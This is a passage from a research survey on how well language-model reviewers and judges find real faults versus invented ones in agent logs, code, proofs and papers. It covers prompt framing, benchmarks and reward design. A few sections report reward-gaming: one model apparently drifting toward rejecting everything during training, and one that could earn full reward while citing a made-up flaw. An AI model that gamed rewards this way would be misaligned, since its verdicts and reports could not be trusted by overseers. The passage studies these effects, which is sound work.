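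Even a careful reader would report many false findings in these collections, because the answers are rare. When Zhang and colleagues gave the agents samples of 100 documents, half of them correct answers, the average F1 was 93% to 94%. A reviewer with 93% precision and 93% recall on such a sample wrongly flags 7% of the documents that aren't answers. With the same error rates, its precision would be 41% if only 5% of the documents were answers. The three leading agents had higher precision than that, 61% to 65%, so rarity alone is more than enough to explain why their precision fell.

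An agent can make this worse by overestimating how common faults are. In the task on clinical notes, Opus told its sub-agents to expect errors in about half of the notes, when only 3.8% contained one. After two rounds of review, the sub-agents had flagged 7.4% of the notes. They caught nearly all the real errors, but about half of their flags were false.

### Shrinking the search

If an agent doesn't read everything, a good index could at least direct it to the right places. *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes such an index for the logs of coding agents that had failed at a task. Their system works in three stages.

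CodeTracer first converts the log into a standard form. Agent programs store their logs differently, so CodeTracer looks for a parser that fits and writes a new one if it finds none. The output is a list of steps, each with the action, what the agent saw, any file changes, and any test results.

CodeTracer then arranges the steps in a tree and gives each one a short summary. A step that changes the code or its environment starts a new branch below, while a step that only looks at something, such as opening a file, stays at the same level as the step before it. The tree shows which actions changed something and the conditions under which the agent took each later action.

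In the last stage, a model reads the tree, picks suspicious regions, and opens individual steps in the full log. It can label a step incorrect only if the step changed something and was wrong given the evidence at the time. Useless exploration has a separate label, so a failed search doesn't have to count as an error. The instructions also forbid labeling unopened steps or using a script to label steps in bulk, which rules out the kind of verdict that GPT-6.1-Sol's keyword rules produced.

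The researchers compared the steps the system flagged with the steps that human annotators had marked. They also added the parts of the system one at a time. Each cell gives precision, then recall:

| Configuration | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 16.6% / 15.8% | 16.7% / 21.5% | 13.1% / 21.7% |
| Simple diagnosis loop (Mini-CodeTracer) | 20.5% / 26.2% | 26.0% / 21.4% | 24.1% / 21.0% |
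| With standardised steps | 27.8% / 33.5% | 31.6% / 29.9% | 29.7% / 28.9% |
| With the tree (full CodeTracer) | 40.5% / 54.9% | 45.0% / 51.5% | 43.2% / 49.6% |

The tree brought the largest improvement for all three models. Precision and recall both rose, so the improvement did not come merely from flagging more or fewer steps. The full system also used fewer tokens. GPT-5 used 31,100 per log with it and 58,500 without it. Still, more than half of the steps the full system flagged were ones the annotators had not marked.

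The size of the advantage is uncertain because the paper's main results and appendix are incompatible. In the main results, the full system's F1 is 27 to 29 points above that of Mini-CodeTracer. In the appendix, the lead is 1.2 points for short trajectories, 3.8 for medium ones and 5.1 for those over 40 steps. No weighted average of these three figures can reach 27. F1 in the main table seems to be calculated differently for Mini-CodeTracer than for the other systems, which may explain part of the gap, but applying one formula throughout still leaves a lead of about 24 points. The results also conflict on how the lead changes for long logs. It grows with length in the appendix, but in the main results it is slightly smaller on hard tasks than on easy ones.

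The model is told to assume that there may be several incorrect steps in different stages, and not to stop at the first. This suits a benchmark that Li and colleagues built from runs with clear chains of failure. On a run with one error or none, the same instruction could encourage the model to report more errors than there are.

DRIFT, the system that accompanies TELBench, instead reads the whole trajectory. It lists the claims the research agent made, checks what evidence the trajectory contains for each, and traces which later steps relied on the unsupported ones. It doesn't count ideas the agent tried and dropped as errors. On the hard trajectories, DRIFT raised precision from 39–53% to 64–69% and recall from 11–23% to 31–41%. It still found the first error in only 7–12% of those trajectories, and with GPT-5.4 it used about three times as many tokens as the plain model.

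An agent program without such a method was less reliable. Running the same models inside the general coding agents Codex and Claude Code helped in some cases and hurt in others. DeepSeek-V3.2's precision on easy trajectories fell from 34% by itself to 17% inside Codex.

### Length mixed with difficulty

Most of these comparisons can't isolate the effect of length, because long trajectories differ from short ones in other ways. A failing agent often keeps trying. In GAIA, a set of web-research tasks that Fan and colleagues used as one of their sources, failed runs averaged 7.8 steps and successful runs 4.0. Experts marked 63% of the steps in the failed runs as incorrect, compared with 12% in the successful ones. The longest quarter of runs probably contains more than its share of failures. A model that calls too many steps correct would score worse on those runs even if length made no difference.

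The kind of error also changes with length. Qi and colleagues found more minor errors in longer runs, and these may be harder to label. TELBench's researchers considered the subtlety of the errors as well as length when deciding which trajectories were hard. This may be why precision rose on TELBench's hard trajectories but fell on CodeTracer's hard tasks, where the full system with GPT-5 dropped from 50% to 37% in precision and from 56% to 44% in recall.

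Zhang and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of size by drawing smaller collections at random from each full one, which kept the documents about equally difficult at every size. As the collections grew from a tenth of their full size to the whole, average recall fell from 80% to 48% for GPT-6.1-Sol and from 84% to 53% for GPT-6-Astra. Precision barely changed. Recall fell only from 84% to 81% for Opus 5.5, which delegated the reading to sub-agents. The larger collections caused more misses mainly because two of the agents read a smaller share of the documents.

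A model that receives everything in one prompt can't skip files in this way, but it may still invent things. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 models on documents generated from templates at three fixed lengths. Some questions were about people or details that didn't appear in the documents, so any specific answer was invented. At their best settings, 19 of the 26 models tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens invented answers more often at the longer length, and the other seven did so less often. The size of the change varied widely. Between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, the rate of invented answers rose from 7% to 10% for Qwen3 Next and from 7% to 70% for GLM 4.6.

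Roig, who works for the AI company Kamiwaza, tested only models with downloadable weights, and tested them on answering questions rather than reviewing. But describing a clause that isn't in the contract is the same kind of mistake as answering a question about a person who isn't in the documents. Being good at finding facts did little to prevent this mistake. Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of the questions about facts in a single document correctly at 32,000 tokens, but invented answers to about half of the questions about facts that weren't in the documents.

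## What makes a reviewer report a fault or stay silent

A reviewer that has read the right passage still has to decide whether its suspicion of a fault is strong enough to report. The wording of the request and the model's training both affect how strong that suspicion must be.

### Telling the reviewer how many errors to expect

Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, tested the effect of the request by changing one sentence in the prompt. Yang used 123 four-sentence passages from essays by learners of English. A human annotator had marked three to seven errors in each passage, about five on average. Yang gave six models every passage with each of five prompts. One prompt asked whether the text had any grammatical errors, and another stated that it had some. The other three stated an exact number of errors, either the annotator's count, two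 more, or two fewer.

The table shows how far each model's average number of reported errors was above or below the annotator's count:

| Model | Neutral question | Told errors exist | Told true count | Told two too many | Told two too few |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.2 | +2.1 | 0.0 | +2.0 | −1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.3 | +7.9 | +0.1 | +2.0 | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.2 | +0.7 | 0.0 | +2.0 | −1.6 |
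| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +2.7 | 0.0 | +1.9 | −1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.1 | −2.3 | −2.4 | −2.4 | −2.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.8 | −2.7 | −2.8 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

Telling the models that errors existed made little difference. The rise in reported errors was statistically significant for only two of them, at about half an error per passage each. Giving the models an exact number had a much larger effect. Switching between the two false counts, which were four errors apart, changed the number of errors the GPT and Claude models reported by 3.3 to 3.7. The number barely changed for the Gemini models, which reported too few errors under every prompt.

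The annotator had not marked most of the extra errors the models reported. Yang compared each list with the annotator's corrections using F0.5, which weights precision above recall. All six models scored lower with the inflated count than with the deflated one. If each match pairs one reported error with one marked error, the scores imply that the GPT and Claude models gained at most about one match per passage from their three or four extra reports, and GPT-5.4 gained almost none. Although the matching was lenient, some of the unmatched reports may be correct, because a single annotator can overlook errors.

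In one passage with four marked errors, GPT-4o reported only the non-word "theirselves" when asked the neutral question. When the prompt claimed six errors, it reported "theirselves" again and added four misplaced spaces before punctuation and one unnecessary article, but it still missed the other three marked errors. Yang counts all five additions as invented. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported similar spaces in another passage, so the spaces may have been in the text the models received, though they would still be trivial errors.

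Telling a reviewer to expect few errors can make it leave out real ones. Haiku reported 11 errors in a passage with four marked ones, but only two when the prompt said there were two. One of the findings it dropped was the misspelling "intesively".

Asking for fewer findings improves a list only if the model drops its weakest findings first. When the prompt gave the true number of faults instead of asking the neutral question, Sonnet went from about eight findings per passage to five, and its F0.5 rose from 0.28 to 0.51. GPT-5.4 went from about twelve to five, but its score stayed at 0.20. It seems to have dropped correct and incorrect findings in similar proportions.

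Real review requests rarely include an exact count, and a model told that a text has six errors has some reason to look for six. So these results show how strongly a request can influence a reviewer, but they don't measure the effect of ordinary requests.

### Asking for every hidden bug

A request can also encourage over-reporting without specifying a number of findings. In *CR-Bench*, Pereira and colleagues tested two code reviewers on 174 code changes, each of which introduced a known bug. The single-shot reviewer reads the change once and lists its findings. The Reflexion reviewer does the same, then gets its list back with a warning that it probably missed important bugs and the instruction "When in doubt, KEEP the issue."

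Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the comments into hits on the known bug, other valid suggestions, and noise, meaning comments that were wrong, irrelevant or of no practical use. The comment counts below are approximate, calculated from the published percentages:

| Reviewer | Known bugs found | Comments | Noise comments | Useful comments per noise comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, single-shot | 47 (27%) | 1,320 | 220 | 5.1 |
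| GPT-5.2, Reflexion | 57 (33%) | 1,120 | 380 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5-mini, single-shot | 32 (18%) | 910 | 230 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5-mini, Reflexion | 48 (28%) | 1,500 | 790 | 0.9 |

With GPT-5.2, the Reflexion reviewer found ten more bugs and wrote about 160 more noise comments, or about 16 for each extra bug. With GPT-5-mini, it wrote about 35 for each extra bug. Whether the extra bugs justify the added noise depends on the bugs.

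The second look may not explain the whole difference, because the reviewers' first prompts also differed. The Reflexion reviewer's was stricter, asking only for bugs the model was confident about. That should have reduced noise, so the later request to find missed bugs and keep doubtful ones probably caused the increase.

Other instructions raise the threshold for reporting a fault. The prompt for a mathematics checker in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tells the model to accept a solution when a suspected issue is ambiguous "rather than hallucinating an error", and to reject one only for a specific error that changes the answer. A checker that follows this rule should raise fewer false alarms, but it will also let through errors that it suspects but can't identify specifically.

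Some reviewers find more faults when the prompt tells them what to check. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, had two open-weight models review 55 machine-learning papers with 145 injected faults, such as a speed-up in the abstract that contradicted the results. The models found 12.1% of the faults when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when the prompt also told them to check numbers, claims and figures against each other.

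This instruction may have lowered the models' threshold for reporting a fault, or it may have led them to make comparisons they would otherwise have skipped. Alharbi used it only on papers with injected faults, so there is no false-alarm rate from clean copies to distinguish the two explanations.

### Six judges on long agent runs

Models also differ when given the same request. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* with Traverse, a benchmark of 1,423 agent runs with 44,341 steps. The agents repaired software, worked in a computer terminal or analysed biological data. Software and terminal runs averaged about 30 steps, and the longest had 200.

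Human annotators marked the first mistake in each failed run. They used CodeTracer's test for an incorrect step, but also required that the step led the agent away from any path to a solution. Two annotators worked independently, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement between the first two, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was.

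The researchers focused on the first mistake because later ones often follow from it. In software runs, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. A reviewer that lists every wrong step could therefore list many consequences of one mistake.

Six frontier models read each run and returned the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there was none. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on software, finding that step in 26.8% of failed runs, and GPT-5.5 did best on terminal work, with 32.3%. On failed software runs, GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 21.9% but came within three steps in 48.7%.

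The answers also show how readily each model flags a run at all. Rahman and colleagues give precision and recall, from which we can calculate the share of correct runs that each judge flagged. "Located" is the share of failed runs in which it picked the exact step:

| Judge | Software: failed runs flagged | Software: correct runs flagged | Software: located | Terminal: failed runs flagged | Terminal: correct runs flagged | Terminal: located |
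|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 55% | 22% | 98% | 79% | 32% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 74% | 54% | 19% | 84% | 62% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 48% | 27% | 97% | 70% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 66% | 39% | 18% | 92% | 72% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 34% | 12% | 93% | 58% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 17% | 7% | 92% | 51% | 25% |

On software, the judges that catch more failed runs also wrongly flag more correct ones. We would expect this if the judges differed mainly in their threshold for reporting a fault. Their sensitivity $d'$, which measures how well they tell failed runs from correct ones, is low, between about 0.5 and 0.8, while the threshold $c$ ranges from −0.5 for GPT-5.5 to 0.7 for Opus. GPT-5.5 flags too many correct runs, and Opus misses two thirds of the failures.

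A judge's threshold can also change with the material. Opus flagged 17% of correct software runs but 51% of correct terminal runs, although the two prompts differed only in how they described the task. A model found to over-flag or under-flag on one kind of run may therefore not do so on another.

Some of these alarms may be reasonable. In the wider collection of 2,518 runs, 588 failed, but annotators could not mark any single step as the decisive mistake. If runs like these were labelled correct, a judge that flagged one identified a real failure.

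Rahman and colleagues conclude from high detection scores that detecting a failed run is much easier than locating the mistake, but those scores are due in large part to the high proportion of runs in the benchmark that failed. F1 for detection reached 88% on terminal runs. Three quarters of those runs had failed, so a judge that flagged every run would score 86%. On software runs, the same judge would score 68%, and only GPT-5.5 did better, at 70%.

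Individual findings are less reliable than verdicts on whole runs. GPT-5.5 flagged about 412 software runs, and in 67 of them (16%) it named the step that annotators had marked as the first mistake. Some of the other steps it named may have been real mistakes that came later, but the reader would still have to find the first one.

### OpenAI's critic and its successor

OpenAI researchers encountered the trade-off between real and invented findings two years earlier. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on short pieces of code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then rated critiques of the code. The researchers trained a second model to predict these ratings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the second model scored highly.

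CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did. Critiques with more claims were more likely to catch the bug, but also more likely to contain an invented problem or a nitpick. Models that invented bugs more often also caught more real ones.

The researchers' system generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest score, which was its predicted rating plus a bonus for each passage it commented on. A larger bonus produced longer critiques that covered more real problems but also contained more false claims, so the researchers could control this trade-off by adjusting the bonus. They did not know which setting was best for training other models, because comparing the settings properly would have required a separate, expensive round of training for each.

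Training did not cause CriticGPT to over-report. Without the search through candidates, CriticGPT was more conservative than ChatGPT, with higher precision and lower recall. One likely reason is that the contractors were instructed to prefer critiques that were accurate, concise and free of nitpicks, as well as comprehensive. CriticGPT had higher precision and higher recall than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training, so training had also improved its sensitivity.

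Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the reviewer OpenAI later trained as part of GPT-5-Codex. It can search the whole repository and run code. OpenAI deliberately gave up some recall for precision, because developers stop using a noisy reviewer. The aim was to report findings with a high expected value:

$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

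A finding is worth reporting when this value is above zero, which means when

$$P(\text{correct}) > \frac{C_{\text{verification}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{saved}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}$$

Suppose checking a finding takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A fault that would waste an hour if missed is worth reporting if the reviewer is more than 21% sure of it. A fault that would waste 6 minutes is worth reporting only if the reviewer is more than 94% sure. A reviewer that uses the same threshold for both will report too many minor faults or too few serious ones.

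Users can move the threshold by asking for only the most critical issues, as many findings as possible, or something in between, which trades precision against recall. However, GPT-5.1-Codex with repository access improved on GPT-5 in both, which a change of threshold alone can't achieve. OpenAI reports that authors within the company changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, but an author may leave code unchanged even when the finding is correct.

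Trębacz and colleagues also warn against using the same model both to train code-writing models and to review code for people. They accept an over-sensitive checker in training because catching mistakes matters more there than avoiding false alarms. Developers who used the same checker would have to read all those false alarms.

### How rewards move the threshold

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many reviews, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring reviews more likely. The threshold the model learns for reporting a fault therefore depends on how much a false alarm and a miss each lower the score.

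Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, studied Arbiter, a model that judges solutions to programming-contest problems. Of its 20,000 training programs, 85% were faulty. In a trial run that rewarded only the right verdict, the training reward rose, but accuracy on separate programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The model also mostly stopped testing the programs, and its tool calls fell from 4.9 per review to less than one. It seems to have moved towards rejecting everything, which would have earned the reward on 85% of the training programs.

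So the researchers changed the reward. Correctly accepting a program earned 1 point, but correctly rejecting one earned only 0.05 on its own. To earn most of the remaining points, Arbiter also had to provide a valid input on which the program failed. Training with this reward raised Arbiter's average accuracy from 71% to 87% on a benchmark of correct and faulty programs.

They also compared two otherwise matched training runs, one of which had an extra penalty for accepting a faulty program. On the harder part of the benchmark, with 210 correct and 420 faulty programs, the published scores give these results:

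| Training | Faulty programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra penalty | 46 (11%) | 49 (23%) | 1.96 |
| Extra penalty for accepting faulty programs | 31 (7%) | 78 (37%) | 1.78 |

The penalty led Arbiter to reject 15 more faulty programs and 29 more correct ones. Sensitivity fell only slightly, so the main effect was a lower threshold for rejecting a program. The comparison covers only one pair of training runs, but it is the most direct evidence here that a reward can make a reviewer over-report. Deng and colleagues left the penalty out of the final version.

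### Why Scout multiplies two recalls

Rewards can also train a reviewer to stay silent. Rahman and colleagues used the labelled runs to train Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters that marks every step of a run as correct or incorrect. They trained it first on written analyses of labelled runs, then with reinforcement learning.

About 91% of the steps in the labelled data were correct, which made the reward hard to design. A reward that required every label to be right would almost always be zero. Averaging the recall on correct steps, $R_c$, and the recall on incorrect steps, $R_i$, would reward a model that finds no errors. If it marks every step correct, then $R_c = 1$ and $R_i = 0$, so it earns 0.5.

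A model that marks every step incorrect also averages 0.5, as does one that flags steps at random. If the random model flags a share $q$ of all steps, then $R_c = 1-q$ and $R_i = q$, which average 0.5 for any $q$. A model that is only starting to recognise mistakes may therefore score no better than a silent one, and it scores worse if it flags correct steps more often than incorrect ones.

Rahman and colleagues multiplied the recalls instead. The table compares the two rewards on an invented run with 27 correct steps and 3 incorrect ones:

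| Behaviour | Incorrect steps flagged | Correct steps flagged | Average | Product | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0 of 3 | 0 of 27 | 0.50 | 0 | none reported |
| Flags everything | 3 of 3 | 27 of 27 | 0.50 | 0 | 10% |
| Poor attempt | 1 of 3 | 9 of 27 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cautious | 1 of 3 | 0 of 27 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 100% |
| Eager | 2 of 3 | 9 of 27 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 18% |

Multiplying the scores gives zero for both silence and flagging everything, while the poor attempt scores above zero because it finds something. This difference matters because Scout's training compares four analyses of the same run and favours the better ones. Averaging the scores would give the poor attempt no advantage over silence.

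Rahman and colleagues liken the flaw in the average to the over-flagging they saw in frontier judges, but marking every step correct is under-flagging. The product may even encourage over-flagging on failed runs. In the table, it is higher for the eager reviewer, with 18% precision, than for the cautious one, whose only finding is correct. Each false alarm lowers $R_c$ by only 1/27, and would lower it by less in a longer run.

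Correct runs provide the counterweight. The full reward is

$$r = 0.7\,R_{\text{step}} + 0.3\,V$$

where $V$ is 1 if Scout gives the right verdict on the whole run and 0 otherwise. On a failed run, $R_{\text{step}}$ is the product $R_c R_i$. On a correct run it is 1 if Scout marks every step correct and 0 otherwise, so a single false alarm takes the reward from 1 to 0. The verdict term also gives Scout something to learn from when none of the four analyses finds a real mistake and all the products are zero.

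Rahman and colleagues report that, on runs held out from training, Scout located first mistakes better than the frontier judges and balanced false alarms and misses more evenly. Using Scout to choose among several attempts by an agent also raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on one set of terminal tasks. This result doesn't test Scout's threshold, because choosing the best attempt requires only a ranking. They support their case against the average with arithmetic rather than by comparing models trained with the two rewards.

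### Invented faults behind correct verdicts

Training can also reward a correct verdict without checking the reasons for it. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to list the problems in a proof and grade it 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, the reward for the content of the review depended only on how close the grade was to an expert's. As they point out, a model could give a flawed proof the right grade, cite a made-up flaw, and still earn the full reward.

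Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to judge whether the listed problems existed and justified the grade, and multiplied the reward by its score. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grades stayed as accurate as before. The second model also measured this quality, so some of the improvement may come from the first model learning what the second scores highly. Shao and colleagues do not say how often the original model invented flaws.

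In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), the proof checker's reward depends on how well the problems it reports match those that experts marked, but the grading model has instructions not to count a reported problem as false if it is raised after the first fatal error. The checker may therefore be able to add doubtful findings after that error without lowering its reward.

### Does scoring for recall cause over-reporting?

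If a reward depends only on recall, a reviewer can earn the maximum reward by flagging everything. But none of these studies trained a reviewer on recall alone and then counted its false alarms on clean material. The closest test is Arbiter's extra penalty, which increased false alarms.

Training can also make reviewers report too few faults. *VULPO* (2025) found that vulnerable code was harder for a model to judge than safe code, and that reinforcement learning tended to make the model conservative. The researchers countered this with larger rewards for correctly identified vulnerabilities. CriticGPT also became more conservative in training. Whether training makes a reviewer report more or fewer faults seems to depend on what the reward penalizes, how many training examples are faulty, and which answer is easier to get right.

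Recall-based training is only a possible explanation for how readily general-purpose models report faults. Rahman and colleagues tested finished models, so their results can't show why GPT-5.5 flags so many correct runs or why Opus flags so few on software. The results also can't explain why the judges Fan and colleagues studied sometimes applied rules too strictly.

There is clearer evidence that benchmarks measuring only recall can favour a reviewer that over-reports. Deng and colleagues used UOJ-Bench, a benchmark in which every program was faulty. Before training, the model behind Arbiter rejected about 87% of these programs when it could only read them, and about 69% when it could also run code. Running code therefore lowered its recall, but helped it find an input that broke the program in more cases, from 17% to 41% of the easier ones and from 11% to 31% of the harder ones.

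A third of the programs in the second benchmark were correct, so it could show how often the model rejected correct code, which recall does not measure. When the model did not run code, its verdicts were right about 65% of the time, slightly less often than if it had rejected everything. When it ran code, its accuracy rose from 66% to 86% on the easier programs and stayed at about 65% on the harder ones. A developer who compared the two versions using only faulty programs would have picked the one that did not run code, because it rejected more programs, even though it had less evidence for doing so.

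## Separating serious faults from minor ones

A reviewer can raise no false alarms and still produce a list that is hard to use. If one fault is serious and a dozen are minor, the reader has to work through all of them to find the serious one.

### Real errors that did not cause the failure

Qi and colleagues counted local errors in the logs of 50 failed agent runs, where a local error is any step that contradicts the task, an earlier result or itself. The runs had 1,373 steps in total and came from two benchmarks that already labeled each run's critical error. Three annotators found 381 local errors, including the 50 critical ones.

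A perfect detector of local errors would report all 381 with no false alarms. But if the reader wants to know why each run failed, only 50 of those findings explain the failure, a precision of 13%. The reader would have to check between six and seven other errors for each critical one.

The agents later repaired 205 of the 331 non-critical errors (61.9%). Another 104 (31.4%) persisted, because later steps still relied on them. The other 22 stayed in the run without affecting anything. In one case, the agent counted four search results as two, but no later decision used the count.

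A reviewer that left out the repaired and harmless errors would report 154, and its precision would rise to 32%. To raise precision further, it would have to choose among errors that all persisted, some of which may only be consequences of an earlier mistake, as in Traverse.

These figures are rough. A step counted as an error only if all three annotators marked it, so there may have been more errors and the 13% may be too high. The annotators also agreed poorly on what happened to each error afterwards (a kappa of 0.38). The paper says it kept only unanimous labels, yet all 331 errors have a label, which doesn't fit with agreement that low.

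Some readers may want the other 331 errors too. A developer trying to improve the agent in general could learn from the miscounted search results, even though the mistake did no harm in that run.

### Following each error to its effect

Qi and colleagues built TrajDebug, a four-stage system that looks for the critical error by tracing what became of each mistake.

First, a model goes through the log and records possible mistakes. For each one, it must quote both the wrong statement or action and the instruction, earlier result or feedback that contradicts it. If it can't quote both, it discards the possible mistake. To keep long logs manageable, the model receives recent steps in detail and older ones in shortened form.

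Second, TrajDebug merges mistakes that break the same rule. An agent that breaks one rule while planning, acting and checking its work has made one error, so that error should appear in the list once.

Third, the model decides whether the agent corrected the error and whether the error affected the outcome. A correction counts only if a later step returns to the matter and replaces the wrong belief. An effect can be an irreversible action, such as submitting a wrong order, or a wrong belief that still shapes later steps or the final result. It can also be lost time, if the agent needed more than half of the run to correct the error. TrajDebug keeps only errors with an effect:

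| | No effect on the outcome | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Agent corrected the error | Dropped | Kept, because the correction took over half the run |
| Agent did not correct the error | Dropped | Kept |

Finally, the model picks the critical error from those that remain. It doesn't simply pick the earliest, because an early error that wasted time may have nothing to do with the failure.

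In one example, a customer asked an airline's agent to change two flights and consider an upgrade, all for at most $200. The run failed after 49 steps. TrajDebug recorded 15 mistakes, merged them into nine errors, and kept four. At step 13, the agent left a $30 insurance fee out of a cost estimate. At step 25, it offered to upgrade only the outbound flight, although the airline's policy required the same cabin class for the whole reservation. The last two errors were failed attempts to pay for this impossible upgrade. Of the four, TrajDebug chose the error at step 25, as the human annotators had. Without it, the payment errors would not have happened, whereas correcting the insurance fee would have left the impossible offer in place.

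Over seven sets of failed runs, TrajDebug identified the exact critical step 34% of the time on average, compared with 26% for the same model with a plain prompt. On 86 long programming runs, TrajDebug was right 21 times with the third stage and 14 times without it, while the plain prompt was right 15 times. On these runs, a careful list of errors helped only when the system also worked out what each error had done.

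TrajDebug still names the wrong step in about two thirds of cases. Its advantage over the plain prompt shrinks when an agent uses the diagnosis to retry the task. Average success over three sets of tasks rose from 78% to 89% with TrajDebug's feedback, and to 87% with feedback from the plain prompt.

### Causal error graphs

*From Anomalies to Failures* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes anomalies, such as a needlessly repeated tool call, from errors, which helped to cause the failure, and from the failure itself. Its system, CEG-Agent, draws a graph with arrows from each error to its consequences, and every error must have a path to a failure. The graph also includes anomalies, but the system does not use them to explain the failure.

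TrajDebug's output is a single step, while CEG-Agent reports where the error started, how it spread and what made it worse. CEG-Agent's report is more useful to a developer who can't fix the first error but could stop it from spreading. It is also longer and has more claims to check.

The rule that every error must have a path to the failure doesn't keep out errors with no evidence that they mattered, because an automatic repair step restores any path the model leaves out. In 15 of the benchmark's 100 failed runs, the reference graph is empty because the models that produced it found no evidence of a cause in the log. CEG-Agent reported errors in 14 of these runs with Claude Opus 4.7 and in seven with GPT-5.5. The general coding agent Codex, also using GPT-5.5, reported errors in all 15.

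Over the whole benchmark, however, Codex reported too few errors, averaging 1.6 per run compared with 3.9 in the reference graphs and 4.7 for CEG-Agent on Claude. A reviewer that reports too many errors when the log contains no cause can therefore still report too few when it contains several.

CEG-Agent also rates how much fixing each error would help, as high, medium or low. Running on GPT-5.5, it gave a low rating to 56 of the 57 errors that matched the reference. These ratings agreed with the reference 70% of the time because the reference also rates most errors low, but they were no help in deciding what to fix first. Running on Claude, its ratings agreed with the reference only 49% of the time, but they ordered pairs of errors correctly 70% of the time (guessing would give 50%), which matters more to a reader with limited time.

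Even the reference ratings could be misleading. When an agent retried 35 failed programming tasks, it solved six with a hint that listed all the causal errors, three with a hint that listed only those rated high or medium, and five when simply told to try again. Filtering the hints this way did no harm on two other kinds of task, and the numbers are too small to be conclusive. Still, the reader may need to know about an error that looks minor by itself in order to repair the fault.

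### Capping the number of findings

A simpler way to shorten a report is to limit the number of findings. This helps only if the reviewer puts the serious ones first.

Suppose a reviewer has ten findings, three of them serious, and may report only five. If it picks the five at random, the report will contain 1.5 serious findings on average. Their share stays at 30%, so the shorter list loses half the serious findings without becoming any more selective. If the reviewer puts the serious findings first, the report includes all three and their share doubles to 60%.

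Researchers measure this with the hit rate at $k$, the share of documents for which at least one of the first $k$ findings matches the known fault. With a higher $k$, the reader has more findings to check.

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, tested five models on 713 machine-learning papers, each with one injected fault that undermined a central claim. The models could return up to ten passages, with the most significant first:

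| Model | Hit rate at 1 | At 3 | At 6 | At 10 | Median passages returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 9% | 19% | 30% | 39% | 9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 6% | 16% | 28% | 35% | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 9% | 16% | 22% | 23% | 4–5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 13% | 20% | 22% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 16% | 19% | 20% | 4 |

The best model depends on how many passages the reader is willing to check. GPT 5 and Grok 4 perform equally well if the reader checks one passage, but GPT 5 performs far better if the reader checks ten. Much of that lead comes from GPT 5's longer lists. The curves for Grok, Claude and Gemini flatten because those models usually listed only four or five passages.

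GPT 5 ranked the injected fault first in 23% of the papers where it found the fault. Its lists typically had eight or nine passages, so a random order would put the fault first about 12% of the time, or somewhat more often if several passages matched the fault. GPT 5's ranking was therefore better than chance, but keeping only the top three passages would still have lost half of the faults it found.

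A cap on the number of findings can also become a target. Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, asked models for up to five critical problems in each of 245 papers whose authors had withdrawn them because of an error. OpenAI's o3 reported an average of 4.8 problems per paper, and the full five in at least three quarters of the papers. It identified the authors' stated error in 48% of papers, and the evaluators judged 30% of its findings to be real. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported an average of 3.3 problems per paper and identified the stated error in 39% of papers, and the evaluators judged 35% of its findings to be real.

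By these figures, o3 reported about 370 more problems than Gemini over the whole set, but only 57 more real ones, or about one for every six extra reports. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported too few problems. It found nothing in 65% of the papers, and its hit rate was 11%. The precision figures are uncertain because the two judges were versions of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they often disagreed. All of these models date from the first half of 2025.

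Newer models rank their findings better, at least when they look for security holes. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 real code changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. A finding counted only if it explained the root cause. The table compares recall with the share of changes for which the first finding was correct. That share is a range because the judge didn't always identify which finding it had credited.

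| Model | Findings per change | Recall | First finding correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 3.1 | 78% | 46–55% |
| GPT-6 sol | 3.1 | 76% | 45–57% |
| GLM 5.3 | 3.6 | 75% | 50–58% |
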